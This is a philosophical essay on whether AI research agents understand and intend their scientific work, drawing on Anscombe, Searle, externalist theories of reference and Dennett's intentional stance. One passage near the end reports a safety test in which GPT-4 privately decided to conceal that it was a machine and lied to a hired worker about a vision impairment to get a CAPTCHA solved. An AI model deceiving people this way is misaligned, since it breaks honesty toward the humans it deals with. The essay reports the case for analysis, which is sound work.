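# Can AI systems know that what they are doing is science? Understanding and intentionality in large language models

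## What would it be to know that one is doing science?

AI systems now do a good part of what scientists do, including proposing hypotheses, running analyses, operating instruments and writing papers. Whether such a system can understand that this work is an attempt to find something out is a question for philosophy as much as for computer science, and the answer affects how far anyone should rely on the results. The ambition to automate science is old. DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed in 1965, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not fit. A chemist could inspect every step it took. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) points out that how present systems reach a conclusion is mostly hidden.

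Present systems are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. On its own, the model only produces text, in small pieces called tokens. A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it carry out research steps. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop. It gives the model the task, then passes on any tool call the model writes, adds the tool's output to a running record and prompts the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the allotted steps run out.

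Developers often use the term "AI scientist" loosely for research agents. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves it for systems that carry out the whole process from hypothesis through experiment to revised theory with a specified degree of autonomy, and uses "AI scientific assistant" for those that work under close human direction. This distinction is useful, but it is based on which tasks a system performs. Even if a system performed all of them, it would remain an open question whether it understood their purpose at all.

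### One unknown ion

Ríos-García and colleagues turned an exercise from introductory chemistry into a test for research agents. The agent has to identify an unknown metal ion in a solution. (Their samples can contain several ions, but one is enough here.) The agent can add reagents, run flame tests, measure pH, heat the sample, centrifuge it, and observe colours and precipitates. A program simulates the solution, using thermodynamic data to compute what a real one would do. The sample is small, so wasted experiments leave less of it for later tests. At the end the agent submits an answer, and the program marks it right or wrong.

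Suppose the agent adds hydrochloric acid and the tool reports a white precipitate. Silver, lead and mercury(I) would all produce one. The agent then adds ammonia and the precipitate dissolves, which points to silver, because lead chloride would not have dissolved and the mercury salt would have turned dark. The agent correctly answers "silver".

The agent emitted tokens, called a tool, completed a task and found out which ion was present. All of these descriptions seem true of the same run, although the last needs qualifying. There was no actual liquid, the people who set the exercise already had the answer, and a sceptic will say that only people find things out and that the agent is their instrument. Other descriptions are easy to add, such as that the agent took an exam. So the question "did it know what it was doing?" has no answer until somebody specifies which description is meant.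 The agent might well have represented that it was calling a tool without representing that it was finding anything out.

Philosophers use two words here that look alike and mean different things. Intentionality is being about something, as a belief about copper is about copper. An intention is a state of aiming at something, which explains why an agent acts as it does. The label on a jar of silver nitrate is about silver nitrate, and it aims at nothing. Every intention has intentionality, since an aim has to be about whatever it aims at, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose somebody proved that the word "silver" in the agent's output really is about silver. That would not show that the agent was trying to find out whether silver was there. (The adjective is a trap: an "intentional action" is one done on purpose.)

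### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the classic treatment of action under different descriptions. Its main example is a man who moves his arm up and down to pump water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so, so he is also knowingly poisoning the people in the house, who are the leaders of a murderous government. If asked why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is pumping. If asked why he is pumping, he will say that the house needs water, or that he wants those people dead. Each answer describes the same action in a wider setting.

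He acts intentionally under the descriptions that come up as answers to "Why?". Other descriptions of what he is doing are true but do not come up, such as that he is casting an odd shadow on some rocks. If somebody asks why he is doing that and he replies that he had no idea he was, the question no longer applies. An action is intentional only "under a description", in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry.

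Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads Anscombe as saying that the series extends outwards as far as the agent's working sense of how one thing brings about the next. The man at the pump can see how poisoning the leaders would remove the government. He also hopes for a just society afterwards, but he has no idea how removing the government would produce one, so bringing it about is not something he is doing. The agent's sense of how things connect need not be sophisticated, or even correct, but the agent must have one. So if the ion agent is adding ammonia in order to tell silver from lead, it must in some way represent that ammonia would tell them apart.

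Anscombe also claims that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. She models this on the way a person can say where their own legs are. Teichman (2022) explains in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* that a person can say their knee is bent without relying on a sensation, such as a tingle in the knee, as evidence. Anscombe still counts this as knowledge because the person could be wrong.

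Anscombe's best-known illustration shows what is special about knowledge of one's own action. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man has butter on his list and margarine in his basket. The mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by going back for butter. It would be absurd to change "butter" to "margarine" on his list instead. If the detective has written "butter", however, the mistake is in the detective's record, which needs to be changed. Anscombe calls the shopper's kind of knowledge practical knowledge. Borrowing from Aquinas, she describes it as "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge derives from the things known.

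Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that the two kinds of knowledge differ because practical knowledge rests on an intention, whereas ordinary knowledge rests on a belief. An intention sets a standard for what someone does, while the facts set the standard for what someone believes. This view is controversial because most philosophers hold that all knowledge involves belief. If Campbell is right, though, a system with no intentions could have very accurate beliefs about its own operations and still not know what it was doing in the way the shopper does.

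The records that research agents leave behind are full of sentences like "I will now test for silver", and it is natural to wonder which of the two lists these resemble. There is a less flattering comparison as well. Wittgenstein imagined leaves blowing about in the wind and saying to themselves "now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way". Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, uses the leaves to make the point that a running commentary can match the movements perfectly and still not be practical knowledge, because the leaves would have gone the same way without it. The agent's knowledge has to help steer the action. Suppose the ion agent writes that it will add ammonia and then calls the tool with sodium hydroxide. An agent of the shopper's sort, when the discrepancy came up, would normally add the ammonia after all. One of the detective's sort would amend the notes and carry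 on. (The commentary of a language model is at least not idle in the way that the leaves' is, since the scaffold feeds it back in and it affects the text that comes next. Whether it affects it in the right way is another matter.)

A well-known difficulty is that people can be wrong about what they are doing. The man at the pump may say that he is filling the cistern when he is not, because the pipe has a hole round the corner that he doesn't know about. Anscombe plausibly locates the mistake in his performance, but what he said was also false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Schwenkler adds a case that is worse for her. Two pumps look exactly alike, but one serves a different house, and the man has picked the correct one by luck. He is filling the right cistern on purpose, but he hardly knows that he is.

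Schwenkler avoids the problem by giving up the claim that practical knowledge never rests on observation. If the man has a gauge that shows the poison rising in the cistern, he knows what he is doing partly by looking at it. His knowledge is still practical, because he would change what he was doing if the needle stopped. This seems the better standard for a research agent. The ion agent learns that ammonia has gone into the sample only from a tool's message, which could be wrong. Requiring that practical knowledge never depend on observation would exclude the agent for a reason that has little to do with science, and would probably exclude many human experimenters too.

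### Inquiry

So far this applies to action in general, but the relevant description here is doing science, or at least finding something out. Inquiry here means activity that aims to settle a question and is guided by relevant evidence. Both conditions are necessary. An agent that immediately guesses "silver" and happens to be right has answered the question without inquiry. If it instead runs every available test in alphabetical order and then guesses, it has collected evidence but has not been guided by it.

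Ríos-García and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of task. In some, the path to the solution is well defined and the agent has to follow it correctly, as when it builds a model of a surface from known crystal structures. In others, which they call hypothesis-driven, the agent must form hypotheses about something hidden, design experiments that discriminate between them, and revise its beliefs as results come in. Ion identification is hypothesis-driven, but to a degree that depends on the setting. A fixed decision tree is enough for three to five common ions of distinct chemistry, but with fifteen or more, some of which react alike, the agent has to devise its own sequence of experiments. In these harder versions, the best set-up they tried scored below 60 percent, though the models they used have since been overtaken.

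By the description above, working through a decision tree can count as inquiry if whoever follows the tree does so to settle the question and would stop trusting it when the results stopped making sense. It is a minimal sort of inquiry, and from outside it looks the same as following instructions. Inquiry also does not require much understanding of the subject. Scientific understanding is a further achievement, and a student may identify silver correctly without grasping why silver chloride dissolves in ammonia.

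### Four claims that come apart

When people say that an AI system "knows it is doing science", they may be making any of four claims.

In the weakest sense, a system knows that it is doing science if it can label its work as science. When asked what it is doing, the ion agent replies that it is carrying out a qualitative chemical analysis. The reply is true, but it requires only the ability to classify a familiar kind of text.

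A stronger claim is that the system represents the purpose of the work, meaning it represents that there is a question about which ion is present and that the reagents matter because they help answer it. The label alone is not good evidence of this. The evidence would be better if the agent could say which results would have counted against silver, or could tell a useful test from a useless one in an unfamiliar case.

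A still stronger claim is that this purpose guides what the system does. Anscombe's man at the pump shows why this claim needs separate treatment. She imagines him saying that he knew about the poison but did not care, since he was only doing his job. He represents the wider description of his action but denies that he was acting for its sake. His denial does not settle the matter, so Anscombe suggests telling him that the poison is old and will not work, and seeing whether he minds. An equivalent test for the ion agent is to tell it, after it has settled on silver, that the bottle marked "ammonia" contained water. The result with the precipitate is then worthless as evidence for silver, so an agent guided by the aim of finding out which ion is present should reconsider its answer, while one guided by the aim of submitting an answer has no particular reason to.

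The last claim is that the system is answerable for the result, meaning that others can properly demand reasons from it, require it to correct the result, and hold it to account if the result is bad.

These distinctions apply to people too. A technician might measure antibody levels in blood samples without being told whether the study is a vaccine trial or a survey of past infections. She can correctly label her work as science, but she does not represent the study's purpose, so it cannot guide her. She is guided by a narrower purpose: she wants accurate readings, and will repeat a run when the control sample comes out wrong. If asked why she is loading the plate, she can say only that she is measuring antibodies and doing her job. By Anscombe's standard she is not finding out whether the vaccine works, even if her team is doing so with her help. Her readings are no worse for this, and laboratories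 sometimes withhold such information from staff deliberately so that expectations do not bias the measurements.

Once she is told the question, she represents the purpose of the study, but she may go on loading plates exactly as before, because the protocol leaves her nothing to decide. One morning she notices that half the samples have been thawing overnight. The protocol does not mention this, and the machine will still give readings. When she stops the run because the readings would no longer answer the question, the purpose of the study is guiding her.

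A person can also have the guidance without the label. A plumber who traces a leak by closing one valve at a time is conducting an inquiry but would not think of it as science.

Answerability is divided in yet another way. The technician answers for her readings, and the lead investigator answers for the conclusion, including the parts that rest on plates she never saw. Ríos-García and colleagues observe that peer review, replication and the risk to their reputations hold human scientists to the norms of evidence, and that research agents are under no such constraints. That is a little too strong, since a referee can still reject a paper that an agent wrote, and another laboratory can still repeat the work. But no one has yet identified anything the agent loses when a paper is rejected, and if its conclusion turns out to be wrong, the people who ran it have to explain the error.

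## Do a language model's words mean anything?

When the ion agent finishes, it writes that the sample contains silver. If that sentence is not about silver, the agent cannot use it to know that it has been investigating silver, and the same is true of every plan and note in its record. Several philosophers hold that no sentence from a language model is about anything. A research agent might write, for example, "The solution contains silver, because it gave a white precipitate with chloride that dissolved in ammonia." Any chemist would understand this sentence, but philosophers disagree about whether it already has a meaning or the chemist gives it one.

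### Searle's room and the octopus

The oldest of these arguments concerned Roger Schank's program at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could infer that he did not eat it, and enthusiasts claimed that it literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied by putting himself in the computer's place. He imagines sitting in a locked room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some shapes with others. He follows the rules and passes sheets back out. The people outside call one batch of sheets the story, another the questions, and what he returns the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not know that any of it is about a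 hamburger. Searle argues that he has everything the computer has, so the computer does not understand the story either.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. A man in such a room could produce the line about silver without knowing that it had anything to do with chemistry. Searle does accept that machines can think, since he takes the brain to be one.

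The usual objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so no part of him would. This doesn't quite follow, since a patient's immune system can tell apart two viruses that the patient has never heard of. Searle would say that it "tells them apart" only metaphorically, in the way that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and he may be right. But then his reply depends on his conviction that the room clearly doesn't understand Chinese, which is what his critics dispute.

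Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) raises a narrower worry, that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They imagine a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between two people, learns the patterns in their exchanges, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of them. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that people express with them. The octopus receives only the expressions, so on their view it cannot learn the relation. Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) gives an example of the difficulty. The octopus might use the word "coconut" faultlessly and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

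A camera might help the octopus, but by Searle's argument the camera's signals would just be more symbols. A research agent that operates real instruments is already better placed than the octopus, because its readings depend on what is in the sample.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that the octopus argument mistakenly treats understanding as one thing. Suppose somebody carrying a heavy box looks at you and calls out "door!" You might be able to use the word properly in sentences, point to a door, grasp that the person wants help, or open the door yourself. People can have some of these abilities without the others. On Sahlgren and Carlsson's account, a language model can use words properly in sentences, which they call structural understanding. Bender and Koller's definition fits mainly the ability to work out what a speaker wants. Using that as the test,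 Sahlgren and Carlsson point out, would oddly imply that a scripted chatbot, which books restaurant tables and sorts replies into a few categories of intent, understands language better than a model that does well at reading comprehension.

They also change the story so that the octopus has tapped the transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. It might well then have something sensible to tell a person who had only sticks to fend off a bear, though it still could not recognise a bear. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the octopus argument about the line on silver. A model might be unable to recognise a silver precipitate in a test tube and yet know a great deal about how "silver" and "precipitate" are related.

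Searle anticipated the point about kinds of understanding, though, and was not persuaded by it. He says that he understands English well, French less well and German even less, but that his adding machine understands nothing. Even if understanding comes in many kinds, a language model may have none of them.

### The argument from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) start from the premise that anyone's words need the speaker's intentions to have a meaning. In one example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally assume that she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even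 though all her listeners understood it differently. Words like "tall" also depend on the speaker's intention, since a boy of 130 centimetres is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being.

The results line is similarly ambiguous. "Solution" could mean the liquid or the agent's submitted answer, since an answer that lists silver among several ions might also be said to "contain" silver. "It" could refer to the solution or to the silver. A chemist will immediately settle on one reading, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye take Sita's case to show that the most natural reading need not be the correct one.

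An obvious objection is that this makes some outputs ambiguous, not meaningless. The reply is that marks on a page have no meaning of their own and could be given infinitely many. Conventions give them one, but conventions vary: in Canada "boot" means footwear, while in Britain it can also mean the storage space of a car. Communication works only if speaker and audience use the same convention, and the speaker's intention determines which one applies. Intention is not sufficient, because nobody can make a word mean whatever they please, but on this view marks have no meaning without it.

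The second premise is that language models have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an implicit intention, since small children can talk without having the concept of a convention. They explain an implicit intention as a link between an inner representation and what the speaker does. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her sentence was about an animal because the animal concept led her to speak.

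They give several reasons why a model cannot have even this much. The software that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency, with little regard for which pieces carry meaning. Each token is then assigned a vector, which is a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. The same type of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so the model has no indication that its input is language. Finally, the model is trained to predict tokens. If it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together, and if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict the missing token. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she will recall something about the F train, whereas the model can draw only on token statistics. If a model's outputs need intentions in order to mean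 anything, and it has none, then its outputs mean nothing.

The second premise looks like the weaker one. The claim about "bat" fits an earlier technology better than language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes older systems that gave "bank" the same fixed vector for rivers and finance. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Millière and Buckner's later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), explains that a token's vector in a transformer starts out generic, and each layer then revises it based on the surrounding tokens. So the vector for "solution" in a sentence about precipitates can end up quite different from its vector in a sentence about equations. Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens just because it was trained to predict them.

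Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition seems to make it an empirical question whether a model has implicit intentions. One would look for an inner state that corresponds to the liquid rather than the answer, and check whether it explains what the model writes. Researchers have done something similar for grammar. When they erased information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a model's inner states, the model got worse at making its verbs agree.

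Hattiangadi and Schoubye fall back on the claim that any set of vectors, however finely it distinguishes contexts, has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the same is true of any pattern of firing neurons. Something must make one of Sita's concepts a concept of flying mammals, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to explain what that is and why no model could have it. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Mollo and Millière for something a model could have. When developers fine-tune a model on people's preferences, the process favours inner states that contribute to accurate answers, and this could give those states the function of carrying information about the world. Whether it does is controversial, but the claim that a model's words cannot mean anything is hard to defend.

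### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that using a word to refer to something requires much less of a speaker than sceptics suppose. Ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand have said nothing. But if Luke reads that sentence in a very short and unreliable article and texts it to you, he has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. His one substantial belief about Peano can't explain the reference, since it is true only of Gödel.

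Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the user's head. It applies to words for substances as well as to people's names. English speakers referred to water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. If another planet had a different liquid that looked and behaved the same, the word "water" would refer to that liquid when speakers there used it.

Externalism challenges the octopus argument's step from "the model gets only form" to "the model's words do not refer". The words a model is trained on have histories of use, and a word's history can fix what it refers to even if whoever uses the word has no access to that history. On this view, "silver" in the results line would refer to silver because the model got the word from people whose use of it traces back to the metal.

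Mandelkern and Linzen say only that this may be enough. It depends on whether a language model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and perhaps on whether it has a very lightweight intention to use words as others do, and they leave both questions open. They also distinguish whether the word refers from whether the model itself refers to something by using it. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), go further and require no such intention. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever hold that theories of reference contain assumptions that are true only of human beings, and that without these assumptions a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information in its training.

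Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but they deny that a word's history is enough to determine what it refers to. Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even this intention, and that a general willingness to go along with the community would still not settle which sense of "solution" was meant. They also object that, on Cappelen and Dever's account, if a famous boxer is the main source of the name "Muhammad" in the training text, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

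The aardvark example is a weaker objection than it looks, because it shows that deciding on a new use breaks the chain of reference, not that continuing the old use always takes a decision. Millière and Buckner describe two philosophers who use this distinction. Koch argues that a model's design, which makes it carry on past patterns of use, can stand in for an intention to keep the old use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on.

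The problem with "Muhammad" is more serious, and a research agent faces a version of it. The history of the word "solution" may settle what sort of thing solutions are, but not which beaker the line is about. If the agent draws off some liquid and labels it "Fraction B", the label has no history. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They answer that we may credit a model with the intention to refer if doing so best explains its behaviour. In the agent's case, a causal chain at least runs from the tool call that drew off the liquid, through the message that came back, to the label in the record. Externalists disagree about whether such a chain is enough without an intention. Externalism therefore explains the reference of "silver" better than that of "the solution", which is awkward because an experimental result is always about a particular sample.

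### Words in a network

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends so heavily on reference. The term "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists or ever could. People would also recognise a stamp made of glass, or pheromones used as stamps by intelligent ants, even if they had never considered such things, because they know that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a term's meaning lies largely in connections like these.

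People wrote the text that models learn from, so it contains a lot of evidence about how human concepts connect. Piantadosi and Hill think that models have recovered some of these connections, but not all. They say that finding out which ones requires examining how a model's inner states relate to each other, because knowing its training data and architecture isn't enough. They see reference as one optional part of a word's role.

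In the results line, "silver" would get its meaning from its links with chloride, white precipitates, ammonia and so on. This ties meaning more closely to inquiry than externalism does, since on an externalist view Luke can refer to Peano without any idea how to check what he has said. A system with the right links for "silver" would predict that the precipitate would not dissolve in ammonia if the metal were lead, so it would have some grasp of what counts as evidence. But the links alone could not distinguish silver from a lookalike metal with the same reactions.

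Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply using the word "and", which should be the easiest word for conceptual role to explain because it does not refer to anything. Logic courses teach that we can infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's "and" would be meaningless even if the model followed both rules. An electrical AND gate, which switches on only when both of its inputs are on, has the same structure, and nobody thinks that it means "and". The structure amounts to conjunction only if A and B can be true or false, and in their view a model's outputs express nothing true or false.

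That last step relies on the conclusion of their original argument, so it cannot support that argument. It is also unclear how much we can learn about "silver" from the AND gate, since a pattern with thousands of interlocking connections fits far fewer things than one with only four possible states.

Millière and Buckner list older problems with conceptual role theory. If every connection contributes to meaning, any change of mind could change the meaning of every word. It is also uncertain whether correlations among tokens amount to inferences. Block's influential version of the theory requires the network to connect perception with action, and a model on its own has neither, at least in any simple sense. A research agent, however, receives readings and issues commands, which is arguably close to what Block requires.

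### Learning from meaningless sentences

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, but they accept that people learn a lot from them. They think readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. For example, a chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly may reply that a bat is a mammal and has the ability to fly. On their view, "bat" in this reply strictly means neither the animal nor the sports equipment. A reader who took it to mean the equipment would not be misunderstanding the chatbot, because the word has no meaning to misunderstand. Her mistake would be choosing the reading that is much less likely to teach her something.

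A chemist who reads the results line makes the same kind of bet. She takes "solution" to mean the liquid and "it" to mean the solution, and if the line is true on that reading, she gains a true belief about what is in the sample. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she can even gain knowledge, but admit that it is unclear how. If the line asserts nothing, she cannot know what is in the sample the way she knows what a colleague has told her.

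Litmus paper asserts nothing when it turns red, but a chemist can learn from it because its colour depends on the acidity of the liquid. A chemist could learn from the results line in a similar way if agents of this kind reliably produced such lines only when there was silver. The pretence makes the line readable but not reliable, so how far to trust it is a separate question. On this view, the chemist finds out that the sample contains silver, and the agent is a complicated indicator.

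### Meaning and knowing one's purpose

Suppose instead that the externalists are right and every word in the line refers. Words refer so easily on this view that we could infer little about whoever produced them. Luke's message is about Peano, although Luke knows almost nothing about him. The agent's sentence "I am testing for silver" would be about testing for silver, but it might still belong on the detective's list rather than the shopper's. So producing meaningful words is not enough for the agent to know its purpose.

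Words are not strictly necessary either. The plumber tracing his leak can aim at finding it without putting anything into words, but he does need some state that is about the leak. For a research agent, this could be a state inside the model, or perhaps one spread across the model and its running record.

So even if the agent's outputs are meaningless, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim, that alone would not show that the agent doesn't know what it is doing. Their second premise is a bigger threat, because it implies that nothing inside the model is about silver. If they are right about that, the agent cannot have the aim of finding silver, however well it writes. Even if some inner state does represent silver, we would still need to find out whether such a state works as an aim that explains what the agent does.

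## Can a language model do something for a purpose?

Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to have an aim. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) sorts their theories into deep and shallow ones. On a deep theory, a desire is an internal state that represents something and causes behaviour by taking part in reasoning. On a shallow theory, a desire is more like a character trait. Someone is conscientious if she behaves conscientiously across a wide range of situations, whatever goes on in her brain. A language model is more likely to have aims if a shallow theory is right, because its internal workings would not matter.

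### Aims as patterns in behaviour

The best-known shallow theory is Daniel Dennett's. We can predict some things from physics and others, like an alarm clock, from what their makers designed them to do. A third method, which Dennett called the intentional stance, assumes that a system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs and what it can perceive, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. For example, it predicts that a thirsty animal that sees a pool will walk towards it, unless it also sees a predator there. Nobody playing against a chess computer can trace its circuits, so they predict its moves by asking what it wants, such as whether it wants to take their bishop. Dennett held that if this method predicts a system's behaviour well, and no other practical method does, then the system really has those beliefs and desires.

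Dennett added that we should ascribe to a system only the beliefs and desires we need to predict its behaviour. A thermostat may want to keep something within limits, but it can't tell a room from a fish tank, so it has no beliefs about rooms. For the ion agent, "it wants to know which ion is present" and "it wants to submit the right answer" both fit the same run. Dennett's method can choose between them only if they predict different behaviour in some situation.

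Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend a similar view on pragmatist grounds. They point out that nobody can observe another person's mental states either. We say that a woman running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus, because this helps us predict that she will wave at the driver. They think we may talk about models this way when it is similarly useful. But they accept that scientists who study models may need more from such talk than users do, such as consistency with other accepted theories. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's result also needs more than a convenient way of talking to it, because she needs to know what it would have done if the evidence had come out differently.

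Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against taking it literally when people say that a language model knows, believes or intends something. He accepts such talk as shorthand. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, which is harmless because nobody tries to reason with the phone. Language models are so fluent that people easily forget they are using shorthand. Shanahan separates the bare model from the system around it. Asking a bare model who first walked on the Moon amounts to asking which words are likely to follow the question in human text. Knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowledge of a fact about the world, since "twinkle, twinkle little" does not state one. Shanahan accepts that the whole system is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but he denies that a simple question-answering system has any,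 or that it intends to communicate anything. Such a system does not know that a person is asking, and it cannot check its answers against the world.

Shanahan was writing mainly about chatbots, and he did not claim that a system built on a language model could never have intentions. He asked that it be able to update its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world. He allowed that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that formed hypotheses about an image, checked them, and was then retrained not to repeat its mistakes. The ion agent forms and checks hypotheses, but its world is a simulation, and it "learns" only in that each result enters the record and affects what comes next. His warning therefore applies less strongly to research agents than to chatbots.

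Frankish adopts Dennett's approach and reaches a surprising conclusion. He asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also said that if Balzac was Sally's favourite author and she wanted to visit the town where he was married, she should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting the system with a belief about where Balzac married. (In another trial it said Paris.)

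On Frankish's view, a chatbot is "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with many beliefs and almost no desires. Dennett's method is to ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that informing people would meet. Frankish therefore ascribes to it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would, by being informative, truthful or well-evidenced, relevant and clear. On this view the chatbot does not inform or advise anyone.

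Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggested that if a model intended anything, it would intend to predict the next token. Frankish finds this unhelpful, because to predict the Balzac answers that way, we would have to ascribe to the model very detailed beliefs about sequences of words.

It is doubtful that the ion agent is only playing the chat game. Frankish's chess computer has no needs either, but he grants that it wants to play chess because that is the simplest desire that predicts its moves. A lack of needs therefore can't rule out a desire that we must attribute to a system to predict what it does. He also says that we credit people with more desires than the chat game would require because what they say fits with many other things they do. The ion agent says that it will test for chloride and then adds the acid, and what happens next depends on the sample, not on the conversation. There would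 be a case for crediting it with a richer desire if it ran a further test whose absence no reader of its report would have noticed.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that language models do not cooperate with us. A cooperative speaker considers what the hearer is trying to find out and chooses her words accordingly. Almotahari counts this as a kind of respect, and he holds that people engaged in a joint activity owe it to anyone who shows it to them. He argues that we do not owe language models this respect, so they cannot be showing it to us, and what look like their assertions are not assertions. One could instead start from a model's careful attention to our questions and conclude that we do owe it something. Either way, the argument concerns giving one's word to others, which matters more for answerability than for purpose,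 since a hermit who builds a telescope and tells nobody what he sees is still trying to find something out.

### The writer behind the text

These arguments all concern a system viewed from the outside, whereas Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, considers what might happen inside a language model. People write for a purpose, so a model can better predict how a document continues if it represents what the writer believes and wants. To continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", it helps to represent what else someone who would write this believes. Andreas claims that models sometimes form rough representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the model's text in the way that a writer's own intentions would.

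Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, A. Others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. He could predict the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

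He also describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, with 92 percent accuracy. When the researchers set the unit to either extreme, the network wrote praise or complaints accordingly.

These networks were small by present standards, and the aim of praising a pair of trousers is very different from the aim of identifying an ion. But they provide the right sort of evidence for a deep theory, because they have an inner state that stands for an aim, and changing that state changes their behaviour. The difficulty is that the aim belongs to an imagined writer. Andreas says that his encyclopedia network is not itself an A-type agent, though he can make it act like one.

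Millière and Buckner make a related point about the stability of intentions. When a philosophy lecturer explains an objection to utilitarianism, her intention to explain it is part of a wider intention to teach and fits with her other beliefs and plans. A model told to answer as a bird scientist will mostly give facts about birds, but the same model may claim that birds are robots if the next user tells it to answer as a conspiracy theorist.

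Within a single task, however, they allow that a model can have something like intentions. In a safety test, GPT-4 needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and asked a freelance worker to do it. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. People had set the goal, but the model came up with the lie. Millière and Buckner treat the case as an anecdote, since outsiders could not examine the system. Still, it has the structure that Anscombe described. If someone asks why the model claimed to have a vision impairment, the answer is that it did so to get the worker's help, which it sought in order to get past the CAPTCHA.

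### A definition that can be tested

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention mathematically and derives a test from the definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to prefer its action once some other action was certain to produce the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

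This is close to Anscombe's idea of telling the man at the pump that the poison won't work. Ward and colleagues' approach would be to tell him that the people in the house are already dead and see whether he stops pumping.

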